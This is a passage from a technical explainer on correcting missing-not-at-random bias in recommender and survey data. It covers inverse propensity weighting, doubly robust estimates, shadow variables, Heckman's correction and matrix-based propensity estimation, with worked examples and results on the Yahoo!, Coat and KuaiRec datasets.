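To test weighting, researchers train a model on ratings of items that people chose themselves and measure its errors on ratings of randomly chosen items. The Yahoo! music data allow this because listeners rated ten random songs as well as songs they chose. For another dataset, Coat, Schnabel and colleagues paid 290 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to visit a simple online shop with 300 coats and find the one they most wanted to buy. Each worker then rated 24 of the coats they had looked at and 16 random ones, on a scale from one to five. The 6,960 self-selected ratings are for training and the 4,640 random ones for testing.

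The researchers used matrix factorisation, a standard model that describes each user and each item by a short list of learned numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. They trained one version normally and another with each rating's squared error divided by that rating's propensity. For Coat, they estimated the propensities by logistic regression on features such as the worker's age group and the coat's colour. The Yahoo! data have no such features, so they used Bayes' rule and estimated the denominator from 5% of the random ratings, which they left out of the test.

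The mean squared error on random items fell by 48% on Yahoo! (from 1.891 to 0.989) and by 9% on Coat (from 1.202 to 1.093). The larger reduction was on the dataset where the weighted model, unlike the unweighted one, had data on how common each star rating is among random songs.

Saito (2020), in *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback*, compared several ways to estimate the propensities. On Yahoo!, Bayes' rule with the random ratings reduced the squared error from 1.907 without weighting to 1.055. The four estimators that used no random ratings, such as counting how many ratings each user or song has, gave errors between 1.712 and 1.979, and three of them were worse than no weighting. On Coat, Bayes' rule with random ratings gave an error of 1.105, compared with 1.109 for the unweighted model. Saito attributes this small effect to the fairly similar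 distributions of self-selected and random ratings in Coat. The unweighted model was also much better than the one in the 2016 test, so part of that test's 9% gain may come from how the researchers tuned the models.

Weighting did little to improve the order of the recommendations. Saito's unweighted model and the model weighted using Bayes' rule both scored 0.351 on a measure of the quality of each user's top three songs. This is probably because the weights depend only on the star rating, so they mostly lower predictions to a realistic level, which reduces the squared error without changing which songs come first. *Towards Resolving Propensity Contradiction in Offline Recommender Learning* (2019) also found that weighting did not help with ranking, and that a method without propensities ranked items better than weighting with the true propensities. A recommender that only has to choose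 the best items may therefore gain little from weights that greatly improve its predicted ratings.

### Results on newer data

Two newer datasets come from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. KuaiRec combines an ordinary log with a table of how 1,411 users responded to 3,327 videos. The table contains about 99.6% of the possible user-video pairs, so selection among them is hardly an issue, but people who have seen almost all of these videos are probably not typical users. According to *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2026), the full dataset covers 7,176 users and 10,728 videos. KuaiRand contains random videos that the app inserted into ordinary feeds. Its display propensities are known, and the app can record whether a user watched each video, so the data don't depend on users choosing to rate videos.

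Zhang and colleagues (2025) and *PUID* (2026) both compared weighted and unweighted training on Yahoo!, Coat and KuaiRec. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen liked item above a randomly chosen disliked one. Guessing gives 0.5. *PUID* calculates the AUC for each user and averages the results, so its figures can't be compared with those of Zhang and colleagues.

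| | Yahoo! | Coat | KuaiRec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, unweighted | 0.682 | 0.762 | 0.835 |
| Zhang and colleagues, weighted | 0.690 | 0.758 | 0.836 |
| *PUID*, unweighted | 0.587 | 0.661 | 0.678 |
| *PUID*, weighted | 0.593 | 0.663 | 0.745 |

Five of the six differences are below 0.01. Zhang and colleagues estimated propensities by logistic regression and deliberately used no random data, which most companies lack. The differences they report on Coat and KuaiRec are smaller than the variation between runs.

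The exception is *PUID*'s result on KuaiRec, where the selection was artificial. The experiment started from the nearly complete table and kept each entry with a probability based on an estimated propensity for its type of feedback, which left 740,271 entries for training. Weighting can do well when selection follows a simple rule like this, but the other results are closer to what a company could expect from its own log.

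KuaiRand came from two weeks of random insertions, but Kuaishou has since made random insertion permanent, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *ConAlign*. Each time the app builds a feed, it has a small fixed chance of adding a video drawn at random from the whole pool, at a random position. The company could use these data to estimate propensities, but *ConAlign* trains on them directly. One neural network learns from the ordinary log and another from the random videos, and the app ranks videos by the second network's predictions. Because random videos are scarce, the second network also receives the first one's internal representation of each case. During training, a penalty pulls the two networks' representations together, but only for cases that the first network predicts better. In a live test, this method improved long-term engagement and the diversity of users' interests.

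## Outcome models and doubly robust estimates

Weighting corrects a log by modelling which cases enter it. An analyst can instead train a model on the recorded cases, use it to predict the outcome of every case and average the predictions. The doubly robust estimate combines the two methods and converges to the true average as the log grows if either model is correct.

### Filling in missing outcomes

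The simplest *outcome model* for the running example predicts each group's recorded like rate, 80% or 20%, and the predictions average to the true 50%. When there are more features, analysts use a regression or a neural network.

The method requires the data to be missing at random (MAR), because the model is fitted to recorded cases and then used to predict the missing ones. Without the group column, the model would predict 74% for everyone, and the estimate would equal the naive one.

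The model also has to predict accurately for cases that rarely enter the log. Suppose the recorded like rate is 20% among users in their first year with a service, 40% in the second and 60% in the third, and the log contains almost nobody who joined earlier. A straight line fits these figures perfectly and predicts 100% for users in their fifth year, but their actual rate may have levelled off at 60%. Testing the model on held-back records from the same log would not reveal the error. Weighting would at least give the few long-standing users in the log very large weights, which are a visible sign of the problem.

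The quality of the estimate depends on how well the features predict the outcome. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang and Schafer, 2007) shows this for linear regression. The estimate approaches the naive average if the features don't predict the outcome, and the average the analyst would get with no data missing if they predict it almost perfectly.

### The doubly robust formula

The doubly robust estimate starts from the average prediction and adds the prediction errors on the recorded cases, weighted by inverse propensity scoring (IPS):

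estimate = (1/N) × Σ [mᵢ + Oᵢ(yᵢ − mᵢ) / pᵢ]

Here mᵢ is the prediction for case i, Oᵢ is 1 if the log contains its outcome yᵢ and 0 if not, and the sum runs over all N cases.

Suppose the operator in the running example uses an outdated model that predicts 0.7 for group A and 0.4 for group B, for an average of 55%. The prediction is too low for group A, where the 450 recorded users gave 360 likes instead of the predicted 315. Dividing the difference of 45 by the propensity of 0.9 adds 50 likes. In group B, the 50 recorded users gave 10 likes instead of the predicted 20, and dividing the difference of −10 by the propensity of 0.1 subtracts 100 likes. The net correction is −50 likes among 1,000 users, or −5 points, so the estimate is 50%.

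The table shows what happens with other combinations. The propensity for group A is always the true 0.9.

| Predictions for A and B | Propensity for B | Outcome model alone | IPS alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.4 | 0.1 (true) | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 (true) | 0.2 | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| 0.7 and 0.4 | 0.2 | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| 0.7 and 0.4 | 0.02 | 55% | 90% | 10% |

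In the second row, the predictions match the recorded like rates, so there are no errors to weight and the wrong propensity does not affect the estimate. In the last two rows, both models are wrong, and the doubly robust estimate is no better than the outcome model alone in one and far worse in the other.

The average error of the doubly robust estimate, when the analyst uses p̂ in place of the true propensity p, is

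(1/N) × Σ (mᵢ − yᵢ) × (1 − pᵢ / p̂ᵢ)

Each term is the prediction error multiplied by the relative error of the propensity, so it is zero if either factor is zero. For group B in the third row, the average term is (0.4 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.1/0.2) = 0.1. Group B is half of the users, so the estimate is 5 points too high. The last row has the same prediction error, but the second factor is 1 − 0.1/0.02 = −4, so the estimate is 40 points too low.

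If both errors are small, their product is much smaller. Predictions that are 10 points off and propensities that are a tenth too high cause an error of about 1 point. Kwon and Steiner (2026), in *Covariate Selection for Doubly Robust Double/debiased Machine Learning Estimators for Causal Inference*, explain why this matters for machine learning, whose errors often shrink more slowly than ordinary sampling error. If the errors of both models shrink in proportion to n^(−1/4), 16 times as much data halves each error and cuts their product to a quarter, which is as fast as sampling error shrinks. The argument requires cross-fitting both models.

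Kwon and Steiner also describe how an estimate can lose this protection. Suppose a feature affects who enters the log but not the outcome, and only the outcome model uses it. Weighting balances only the features in the propensity model, so if the outcome model also omits a confounder, the weighted correction doesn't fully remove the outcome model's errors, even though the propensity model includes every confounder. Automatic feature selection easily produces such mismatches because it picks features for each model separately. Kwon and Steiner recommend refitting both models with every feature selected for either one, which consistently removed more bias in their simulations.

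Good predictions also make the doubly robust estimate less noisy than IPS. With true propensities and true group rates, its standard error in the running example is 3.1 points, compared with 3.5 for IPS. For the share of users who dislike the item, the standard error falls from 6.2 points to 3.1. The earlier baseline method, which subtracts a constant from every outcome before weighting, is a doubly robust estimate with the same prediction for every case.

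Dance, Orbanz and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations*, apply the same construction to a whole distribution of images rather than an average. In a collection of celebrity photographs, blonde hair is more common among the women than in the collection as a whole. They train an image generator to produce pictures of women with hair colours in the same proportions as the whole collection.

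### Are two wrong models better than one?

In practice both models are usually somewhat wrong. In 2005, Heejung Bang and James Robins recommended using doubly robust estimates routinely, because they give the analyst two chances to be nearly right. Kang and Schafer tested this claim with a simulation in which the models look trustworthy but are both wrong.

The simulated outcome had a true average of 210, but about half of its values were hidden, and the recorded ones averaged 200. Four features determined both the outcome and the propensity, but the analyst saw only distorted versions of them. In a typical sample, a linear regression on the distorted features explained 81% of the variation in the outcome, and the usual diagnostic plots showed no problems. The fitted values of the outcome and propensity models each had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct model.

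Over 1,000 samples of 1,000 cases each, when both models were wrong, the typical error (root mean squared error) was 1.72 for regression alone, 12.10 for self-normalised IPS and 157.21 for the doubly robust estimate. When at least one model was correct, the doubly robust estimate had a typical error between 1.2 and 1.8. A few samples with enormous weights caused much of the error when both were wrong, but the doubly robust estimate also had the largest median error, at 5.32 compared with 1.15 for regression. Kang and Schafer tried several other doubly robust methods, and none improved on regression. Ridgeway and McCaffrey (2007) wrote in *Comment* that the article initially made them second-guess the extensive use of propensity weighting at the RAND Corporation, where they were statisticians.

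Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007) replied in *Comment* that Robins had warned about cases like this simulation in 2000, when he and a co-author wrote that filling in outcomes may be preferable if the weights vary a lot. They reran the simulation and traced the worst estimate to one recorded case. Its true weight was 38.7, but the fitted propensity model gave it 17,068, and the doubly robust estimate for that sample was −2,213.

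They also argued that regression had done well by luck. The undistorted features predicted the outcome almost perfectly, and the wrong regression happened to extrapolate well from the recorded cases to the missing ones. To show this, they swapped the two sets, so the analyst saw exactly the outcomes that had been missing before. The table gives the typical errors with 1,000 cases and two wrong models, calculated from their mean squared errors.

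| | Original simulation | Recorded and missing cases swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Regression alone | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| IPS | 204 | 2.5 |
| Basic doubly robust estimate | 84 | 3.4 |
| Doubly robust estimate by weighted regression | 3.3 | 3.1 |

Regression went from best to worst, and plain IPS did the reverse. The basic doubly robust estimate has an error of 84 here and 157 in Kang and Schafer's version of the same simulation, because one or two extreme samples dominate the result.

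The last row is one of the methods Kang and Schafer had tried. The analyst fits the outcome model to the recorded cases, weighting each by one divided by its propensity, and then averages the predictions as usual. This fitting makes the weighted errors add up to zero, so the correction is zero and a single large weight can't push the estimate far outside the range of the data. In the running example, even a model that predicts the same like rate for everybody gives 50% when fitted this way.

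Robins and colleagues concluded that no estimator is sure to work when the weights vary greatly, and that an analyst should then either not estimate the average or try many models. They suggest fitting several propensity and outcome models and computing the doubly robust estimate for every pair. If a propensity model is right, its estimates should agree across the outcome models. In the running example, the true propensities give 50% with both sets of predictions, while a propensity of 0.2 for group B gives 55% with one and 50% with the other.

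In practice, if the weights are moderate, adding a correction to an outcome model does little harm and may remove a large bias. In the live advertising test at Meta described earlier, estimates that used both models were the most accurate. If a few weights dominate, the basic formula is risky, and the weighted regression is safer.

### Joint learning for recommenders

A recommender is trained to minimize its average prediction error, and the missing outcomes are its errors on unrated user-item pairs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly Robust Joint Learning for Recommendation on Data Missing Not at Random*, apply the doubly robust formula to these errors. A second model, the error model, predicts the rating model's error on each pair. The estimated average error is the average of these predicted errors plus the weighted difference between actual and predicted errors on the rated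 pairs.

The error model has to keep up with the rating model, whose errors change during training, so the method trains them in turn:

1. Estimate the propensities, for example by logistic regression.
2. Hold the rating model fixed and train the error model on the recorded pairs, giving each pair a weight of 1/p̂.
3. Hold the error model fixed and adjust the rating model to reduce the doubly robust estimate of its average error.
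4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the models stop improving.

Wang and colleagues reported better results than earlier methods on four real datasets. Later variants try to limit the harm from small propensities. *Enhanced Doubly Robust Learning for Debiasing Post-Click Conversion Rate Estimation* (Guo and colleagues, 2021) changes the weights in step 2. The variance that a pair adds to the estimate is proportional to (1 − p)/p times the squared mistake of the error model, so Guo and colleagues train the error model to minimise this quantity. Each recorded pair gets a weight of (1 − p̂)/p̂² instead of 1/p̂. A pair with a propensity of 0.1 then counts 729 times as much as one with a propensity of 0.9, rather than 9 times as much. This makes the error model most accurate where its mistakes add the most variance, but it learns mainly from a few unusual pairs. Other variants divide the correction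 by the sum of the weights, as self-normalised IPS does.

Zhang and colleagues also tested these methods on the three datasets from the previous section. On the Yahoo! songs, joint learning had an AUC of 0.696, compared with 0.690 for weighting and 0.682 for no correction. Its gains over the uncorrected model were smaller on Coat (0.768 against 0.762) and KuaiRec (0.837 against 0.835), and the gain on Coat was within the variation between runs. The variant by Guo and colleagues did no better, with AUCs of 0.695, 0.768 and 0.835 on the three datasets.

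Researchers have tested these methods mainly on ratings. Clicks are harder to use because a missing click doesn't show whether the user disliked the item or never noticed it. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) proposes a weighting method for such data and notes that a doubly robust version would have to fill in both each item's relevance and the user's response to it.

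### Targeted regularisation

The analyst can also stabilise the correction by building it into the predictions. This means adding ε/p to each prediction, where ε is a single number for all cases, chosen to minimise the squared error on the recorded cases. With the outdated predictions of 0.7 and 0.4 and the true propensities, the best ε is −0.009. This lowers the prediction for group A by 0.01 and for group B by 0.09, to 0.69 and 0.31, which average 50%. If the operator puts group B's propensity at 0.02, this method gives 46%, whereas the basic formula gives 10%.

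*Doubly Robust Estimation of Causal Effect on CVR with Targeted Regularization* (Dan, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to the conversion rate, the share of clicks that lead to a purchase. A shop may want to know how a coupon affects this rate, since a generous coupon with strict conditions can attract clicks but put off buyers. The basic correction is especially unstable here because it divides by the probability of a click, which is often tiny, as well as by the propensity. Dan and colleagues instead train ε together with the neural network that makes the predictions.

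In 20 simulations, the mean squared error of the estimated conversion rates was 0.00248 for the network with the extra term, 0.00511 for the basic doubly robust estimate, and 0.00981 for the same network without the extra term. Training on clicked cases only, with IPS weights to make the training error unbiased, was better than no correction but clearly worse than the network with the extra term. According to the paper, no theorem guarantees that an unbiased training error leads to an accurate final estimate. Joint learning for recommenders also corrects the training error, so the same caution applies to it.

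Small propensities can still make estimates unreliable. Robins and colleagues found that a similar method, which adds 1/p̂ as a feature of the outcome model, could fail badly in Kang and Schafer's simulation. In a typical sample, the largest value of 1/p̂ was 80 among the recorded cases but 1,800 among the missing ones, so the model had to extrapolate far beyond the data it was fitted to.

### Unmeasured confounders

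Double robustness protects against one badly built model, but not against unrecorded factors that affect both selection and outcome. Tsiatis and Davidian (2007) point out in *Comment*, another reply to Kang and Schafer, that the MAR assumption behind these estimates is equivalent to assuming no unmeasured confounders. Both models use the same recorded features, so an unmeasured confounder biases both.

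Without the group column in the running example, the outcome model predicts 74% for everybody and the propensity model gives everybody 0.5. Each is the best possible model of the recorded data. The outcome model's prediction errors add up to zero, so the doubly robust estimate is also 74%. Trying several outcome models doesn't reveal the problem. If the analyst predicts 50% for everybody instead, the correction is (370 − 250)/0.5 = 240 likes, which brings the estimate back to 74%.

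In the simulation with correlated hidden influences described earlier, Zhang and colleagues found that doubly robust training had a squared error of 3.26, slightly less than weighting but more than twice that of their own method. Their method assumes that a case enters the log when a score exceeds zero. The score and the user's opinion each depend on the recorded features and their own hidden term. The method assumes that the two hidden terms follow a joint normal distribution, and it estimates their correlation and the model's other parameters by finding the values that make the log most probable.

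When the correlation was close to zero, IPS and doubly robust training were more accurate than this method, so Zhang and colleagues suggest combining them. On the Yahoo! songs, the combination raised the AUC from 0.696 for joint learning to about 0.71. On KuaiRec, it scored 0.853, no better than the method without the doubly robust part (0.854). The simulation drew the hidden terms from a normal distribution, which favours the method, and an analyst can't check that assumption directly in a real log.

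## Selection that depends on the unseen outcome

Weighting, outcome models and doubly robust estimates all assume that recorded and missing cases with the same features have similar outcomes. This assumption fails when people's opinions affect whether they respond. Suppose the system in the running example shows the item to all 1,000 users. Those who would like it leave a rating with probability 0.74 and the others with probability 0.26, whichever group they belong to. The log again contains 500 ratings with 370 likes.

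| | Members | Would like the item | Recorded likes | Recorded dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 400 | 296 | 26 |
| Group B | 500 | 100 | 74 | 104 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 370 | 130 |

The recorded like rates are 92% in group A and 42% in group B. An analyst who assumes the data are missing at random (MAR) averages them and gets 67%, which is better than the naive estimate of 74% but still 17 points too high. The true rates among the missing users are 58% in group A and 8% in group B, which a better model of the recorded data would not reveal.

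This kind of selection can also hide differences between policies. In *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the example of users who rate only films they enjoy. Comedies and horror films might then both have only five-star ratings, and a policy that recommends the two genres at random would look as good as any other.

The analyst could work out the two propensities from a random sample by Bayes' rule, but without one, they need outside knowledge about what drives opinions or responses, or about how people behave across many items.

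### Shadow variables

A shadow variable predicts the outcome but, among cases with the same outcome, is unrelated to whether the outcome is recorded. The group meets this definition here, because users who share an opinion are equally likely to rate the item in either group. Let u be the inverse propensity of users who like the item and v that of the others. Each recorded like then stands for u users and each recorded dislike for v users. Both groups have 500 members, so

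296u + 26v = 500

74u + 104v = 500

Multiplying the first equation by four and subtracting the second gives 1,110u = 1,500, so u = 1.351, or 1/0.74. Then v = 3.846, or 1/0.26. The 370 recorded likes therefore represent 370 × 1.351 = 500 users, and the like rate is 50%.

The MAR analysis of the same figures gives 67%. It assumes that the group explains who responds, whereas the shadow-variable analysis assumes that the group affects responses only through opinion. Both assumptions fit the log perfectly, so choosing between them requires knowledge of the users.

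The method also requires the like rate to differ between groups. If half of each group liked the item, the log would contain 185 likes and 65 dislikes from each, and both equations would be 185u + 65v = 500. Every like rate from 37% to 87% would then fit, the same range that the worst-case bounds give without the group column.

*Semiparametric Difference-in-Differences Estimation With Missing Not at Random Data* (Li and Mu, 2026) describes shadow variables from earlier research. In a study of children's mental health, teachers may be more likely to complete an assessment when a child seems unwell, and a parent's report can serve as the shadow variable. Homeowners may hide a high house price, and the construction cost can serve as the shadow variable because it predicts the price and may have no separate effect on whether they answer.

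A shadow variable needs at least as many values as the outcome, because each outcome adds an unknown propensity and each value of the shadow variable adds an equation. Five-star ratings therefore require a shadow variable with at least five values. Li and Mu note that fewer values suffice if the analyst assumes a formula for the propensities. In their study of household debt, they use a variable with two values, urban or rural registration, and assume that each additional unit of debt growth multiplies the odds of not answering by the same factor. This leaves one unknown number to estimate, but the result then depends on the formula.

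Some logs are inconsistent with the assumption about responses. In the original running example, group membership alone determined who entered the log, which had 360 likes and 90 dislikes from group A and 10 likes and 40 dislikes from group B. The two equations then give u = −1.85, which is impossible. Smaller violations can go unnoticed. Suppose users who like the item respond with probability 0.65 in group A and 0.80 in group B, and users who don't like it respond with probability 0.20 in group A and 0.30 in group B. The equations give plausible propensities of 0.59 for users who like the item and 0.33 for those who don't, but they put the like rate at 57% when it is actually 50%.

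### Shadow variables that predict poorly

A shadow variable can satisfy both requirements and still be nearly useless. In the example above, where the groups' like rates are 80% and 20%, the standard error of the estimate is about 3 points. If the rates were 55% and 45%, it would be about 20 points, and the operator would need roughly 41 times as many users to bring it back to 3 points.

Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, used simulations to test how two correction methods perform as the correlation between the shadow variable and the part of the outcome it tracks varies. Ignoring the missing data gave a typical error of 0.50 throughout. With 8,000 cases, both methods reduced the error to about 0.03 at a correlation of 0.5, but only to about 0.3 at a correlation of 0.05. With 500 cases and the weaker correlation, the basic form of one method had an error of 0.73, which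 is worse than no correction.

Ordinary confidence intervals can understate the uncertainty. At a correlation of 0.05, the usual 95% intervals for how strongly the outcome affects responses contained the true value in only 90% to 92% of simulations. A more robust method kept its 95% coverage, but its intervals had finite ends in at most 7% of simulations. Unbounded intervals are appropriate when the data contain so little information.

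Bücker also re-examined a 2013 study he had co-written. A German bank had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 loan applications, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. The study was meant to estimate how much the bank's decisions depended on default risk that the recorded features didn't capture. It used the applicant's months at the current address as the shadow variable because this feature had almost no effect on acceptance. But the feature hardly predicted default either, scoring 0.33 on a test of predictive power for which 10 is the conventional minimum.

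The study's estimate implies that the odds of acceptance were 939 times higher for a good risk than for a bad one with the same recorded features. Values from 1.6 to about 630,000 fit the data, and Bücker does not claim that this range has exact 95% coverage.

None of the bank's other features was suitable, because only the credit bureau score, of the 13, passed the test of predictive power, and it was also one of the three strongest influences on acceptance. Bücker found the same pattern in 1.8 million applications to the lending platform Lending Club, where all six features he checked affected acceptance.

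He proves that this is no coincidence. If a lender accepts applicants using a score that predicts default as well as its type of model can, the score uses every feature that improves the prediction. Any such feature therefore affects acceptance and can't be a shadow variable. An exception is a feature that predicts default in a way the lender's model can't represent. In one simulation, the outcome depended on the square of a feature but the lender's score was linear, so the squared feature predicted the outcome well and had almost no effect on acceptance.

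The same reasoning applies to which items a recommender displays, because it chooses them by predicting what users will like, but not to users' decisions to rate what they see. A feature that predicts liking can therefore work as a shadow variable for responses if the analyst deals with the display filter separately, for example with logged display probabilities.

### Measurements made by language models

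Companies often keep a record of the interaction even when the customer leaves no rating. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) proposes asking a large language model to read each chat transcript and judge, for example, whether the customer's problem was solved. This judgement exists for every customer and can serve as a shadow variable. It doesn't have to be accurate, and even a model that always scores one star too high works, because the method uses only how the scores vary with the true ratings.

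Such scores may be too crude to determine the answer, and Chen and colleagues then calculate the range of values that fit. They use the term *weak shadow variable* for a score that meets the assumption about responses, however little it reveals about the outcome. Suppose users can like an item, dislike it or feel neutral, and the log contains these ratings:

| | Members | Likes | Neutral | Dislikes |
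|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 240 | 20 | 50 |
| Group B | 500 | 80 | 20 | 150 |

There are now three unknown inverse propensities, u for likes, w for neutral ratings and v for dislikes, but still only two equations:

240u + 20w + 50v = 500

80u + 20w + 150v = 500

Subtracting one from the other gives v = 1.6u, and substituting this gives w = 25 − 16u. An inverse propensity can't be below 1, so u must lie between 1 and 1.5. The 320 recorded likes therefore represent 320 to 480 users, a like rate of 32% to 48%. Without the group column, the range would be 32% to 76%. The true rate used to construct the example is 40%. With more outcomes and more scores, linear programming finds the two ends of the range. It is a standard method for minimising or maximising a sum under constraints like these.

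Chen and colleagues tested the method on 3,300 customer-service chats from the Chinese retailer JD.com. Human annotators had rated every chat from one to five stars, so the true average was known. The experiment then hid about half of the ratings:

1. For each chat, a language model played a customer with a randomly drawn personality and stated how likely that customer was to leave a rating. Random draws with these probabilities determined which ratings stayed visible.
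2. Language models judged each chat using 12 different prompts. The prompts asked for the view of that particular customer, a typical customer or a neutral service auditor. Some asked for a score from one to five and others for a yes or no.
3. The method combined the judgements with the visible ratings to calculate a range for the average rating.

The range was 0.23 stars wide on average, compared with 2.05 stars without the judgements. Its midpoint was off by 0.06 stars on average, a smaller error than that of any other method tested. Yes-or-no questions about whether the problem was solved gave the narrowest ranges, at 0.16 stars.

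Prompts that included the customer's personality could predict the rating better, but they tended to be less suitable because they were also more likely to pick up traits that affect whether a customer responds. Chen and colleagues recommend asking factual questions about the service and leaving out the customer's history and character. Among customers with the same rating, the response probability differed by less than 4.5 percentage points between those with different judgements, so the assumption held approximately.

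The experiment is less convincing about real customers because language models simulated the decision to respond. A real customer might rate a chat because of its tone or a long wait, and a judgement that reflects these things would violate the assumption. Chen and colleagues provide a check for this, which measures how much the range widens when the odds of responding can differ, by up to a factor the analyst chooses, between customers with the same opinion but different judgements.

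More data does not remove this kind of uncertainty. The 32% to 48% range in the example would remain with a million users, whereas the 20-point standard error in the earlier example would shrink.

### Instruments and Heckman's correction

An instrument changes whether people respond but is unrelated to what they think. An operator can create one by sending a reminder to randomly chosen users. Suppose half of the 1,000 users receive one:

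| | Users | Ratings | Likes | Recorded like rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 500 | 125 | 100 | 80% |
| Reminder | 500 | 250 | 175 | 70% |

Raising the response rate from 25% to 50% lowered the recorded like rate by 10 points. Randomisation makes the true like rate about the same in both halves, so the difference must come from who responds. If the recorded rate kept falling at the same pace, it would drop another 20 points, to 50%, at a response rate of 100%.

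Li and Mu describe an estimator of this kind, which Shin proposed in 2024. It calculates the gap between the average outcomes of missing and recorded cases:

gap = (recorded average with reminder − recorded average without) / (missing share without reminder − missing share with)

Here the gap is (70% − 80%) / (75% − 50%) = −40 points, so the missing users who received a reminder have a like rate of 30%, and the average for that half is 50%.

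The formula assumes that the gap is the same with and without a reminder, which the reminder experiment does not guarantee. If 60% of all users liked the item, the same log could arise from a gap of −27 points without the reminder and −20 points with it. Without this assumption, the experiment rules out only like rates below 35% or above 85%. The estimate would also be wrong if the reminder annoyed users and changed their ratings.

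The economist James Heckman published a widely used alternative in 1979, which replaces the straight line with a curve. It has one equation for the outcome and another for an unseen willingness to respond, and a person responds when willingness exceeds zero. Each equation has a random error, and the two errors follow a joint normal distribution. If a share p of people respond, the average outcome among them is

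recorded average = true average + c × λ(p)

where λ(p), the inverse Mills ratio, is the average of a standard normal variable among its highest share p. The number c measures how strongly willingness and outcome are related, and it is zero if there is no selection bias. The method takes two steps:

1. Fit a probit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes based on the normal distribution, to predict who responds. Calculate λ for each recorded case.
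2. Regress the recorded outcomes on their features and λ. The coefficient of λ estimates c, and the rest of the equation describes the outcome without selection.

The result can depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Suppose 5% of users rate a service without a reminder, with an average score of 8.06 out of 10, and 10% rate it with a reminder, averaging 7.75. The values of λ are 2.06 and 1.75, so c is about 1 and Heckman's method estimates the true average as 8.06 − 2.06 = 6.0. The straight-line method estimates it as 2.2. Both methods fit the two recorded averages exactly, and the analyst has no data on the 90% who never respond. The difference would be much smaller if most users responded.

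Heckman's method can produce an estimate even without an instrument. But the same features then predict both the response and the outcome, and only the curvature of λ separates the effect of selection from the ordinary effect of those features. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption of a normal distribution. The method from the previous section that models correlated hidden terms relies on the same assumption.

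Chen and colleagues found that Heckman's correction was less accurate than the midpoint of their range. But they predicted who responds from the language models' judgements, which were chosen for the experiment because they barely affect responses. The result therefore doesn't show how the correction performs with a good instrument.

### Patterns in who rates what

A log of many items contains information that a log of one item lacks. Ma and Chen (2019), in *Missing Not at Random in Matrix Completion*, note that someone who never visits London is unlikely to rate restaurants there, and a vegan is unlikely to rate steakhouses. Such habits create blocks in the table of who rated what, even if the log doesn't mention travel or diet. This table is complete, since each user either rated each item or didn't.

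Their method estimates the propensities from this table:

1. Make a matrix with a row for each user and a column for each item. Enter 1 if the user rated the item and 0 if not.
2. Find a matrix of scores that makes these entries as probable as possible when a logistic function turns each score into a propensity. The scores must stay within a set limit, and their matrix must have a low *nuclear norm*, the sum of its singular values.
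3. Train any rating model with the inverse propensities as weights.

Limiting the nuclear norm keeps the method from memorising the table. A matrix built from a few patterns, such as a few types of user with similar habits, has a low nuclear norm, while a matrix with an unrelated value in every cell has a high one. Ma and Chen assume that the propensities have a low nuclear norm, but don't assume this of the ratings. They found visible blocks in the Coat and MovieLens data, which support the assumption.

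They prove that the estimated propensities approach the true ones as the numbers of users and items grow. However, the guarantee for the training error improves slowly. Sixteen times as many users and items halve the main term of the bound, which also contains a factor of at least 10,000 if the smallest propensity is 1%. In their experiments, the method typically worked at least as well as logistic regression or Bayes' rule, and it needs neither user features nor random ratings.

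Whether this solves the problem depends on why people respond. In the original running example, group membership determined who rated the item. If the operator has lost the group column but the groups follow the same pattern on hundreds of other items, the operator can infer each person's group from their rating habits. Weighting then gives the correct 50%.

In the version where opinions determine responses, users' habits can at best be used to identify their groups. The method would then estimate propensities of 322/500 = 0.644 for group A and 178/500 = 0.356 for group B. Weighting by their inverses gives 296/0.644 + 74/0.356 = 667 likes, or 67%, the same as the MAR analysis. To do better, the method would have to infer each user's opinion of this item from the pattern of other ratings, which is impossible if part of that opinion is specific to the item.

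### Substitutes for hidden confounders

The *deconfounded recommender* also uses these patterns, but adds them to the rating model instead of turning them into weights. *The Deconfounded Recommender* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the idea with a film enthusiast who mostly watches westerns and has also enjoyed two Korean dramas, which are hard to find where she lives. An ordinary recommender gives the two dramas little weight. But she was unlikely to come across them at all, so her enjoyment of both suggests that she would like other Korean dramas.

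The method has three steps:

1. Fit a factor model, which works like matrix factorisation, to the table of who rated what. It predicts how likely each user is to encounter each item.
2. Use this prediction, â, as a substitute for the hidden confounders.
3. Fit a rating model that predicts each rating from the user's tastes, the item's attributes and γ × â, where γ is a separate coefficient for each user.

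Wang and colleagues tested it on the random ratings in the Yahoo! and Coat data. The table gives the mean squared errors for users already in the training data, with matrix factorisation as the rating model.

| | Yahoo! | Coat |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 1.963 | 1.422 |
| Weighted | 1.893 | 1.358 |
| Deconfounded | 1.768 | 1.341 |

The method improved most results, but for new users on Coat it raised the error of the same model from 1.490 to 1.540. The comparison also puts weighting at a disadvantage, because the weighted model used the fixed propensity formula from Schnabel and colleagues' film experiment instead of estimating the propensities from the data. Schnabel and colleagues had reached an error of 0.989 on Yahoo! with propensities based on a small random sample. So although the deconfounded recommender needs no random data, it is far from a replacement for it.

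The method relies on a theorem with strong conditions. The factor model must correctly describe how users come across items, the number of items must grow without limit, and no hidden confounder may affect only one item. The case at the start of this section violates the last condition if a user's opinion of one item is unrelated to their opinions of the others. Each rating then gives no information about the rest, so the factor model finds no pattern, the substitute is the same for every user, and the estimate for the item stays at 74%.

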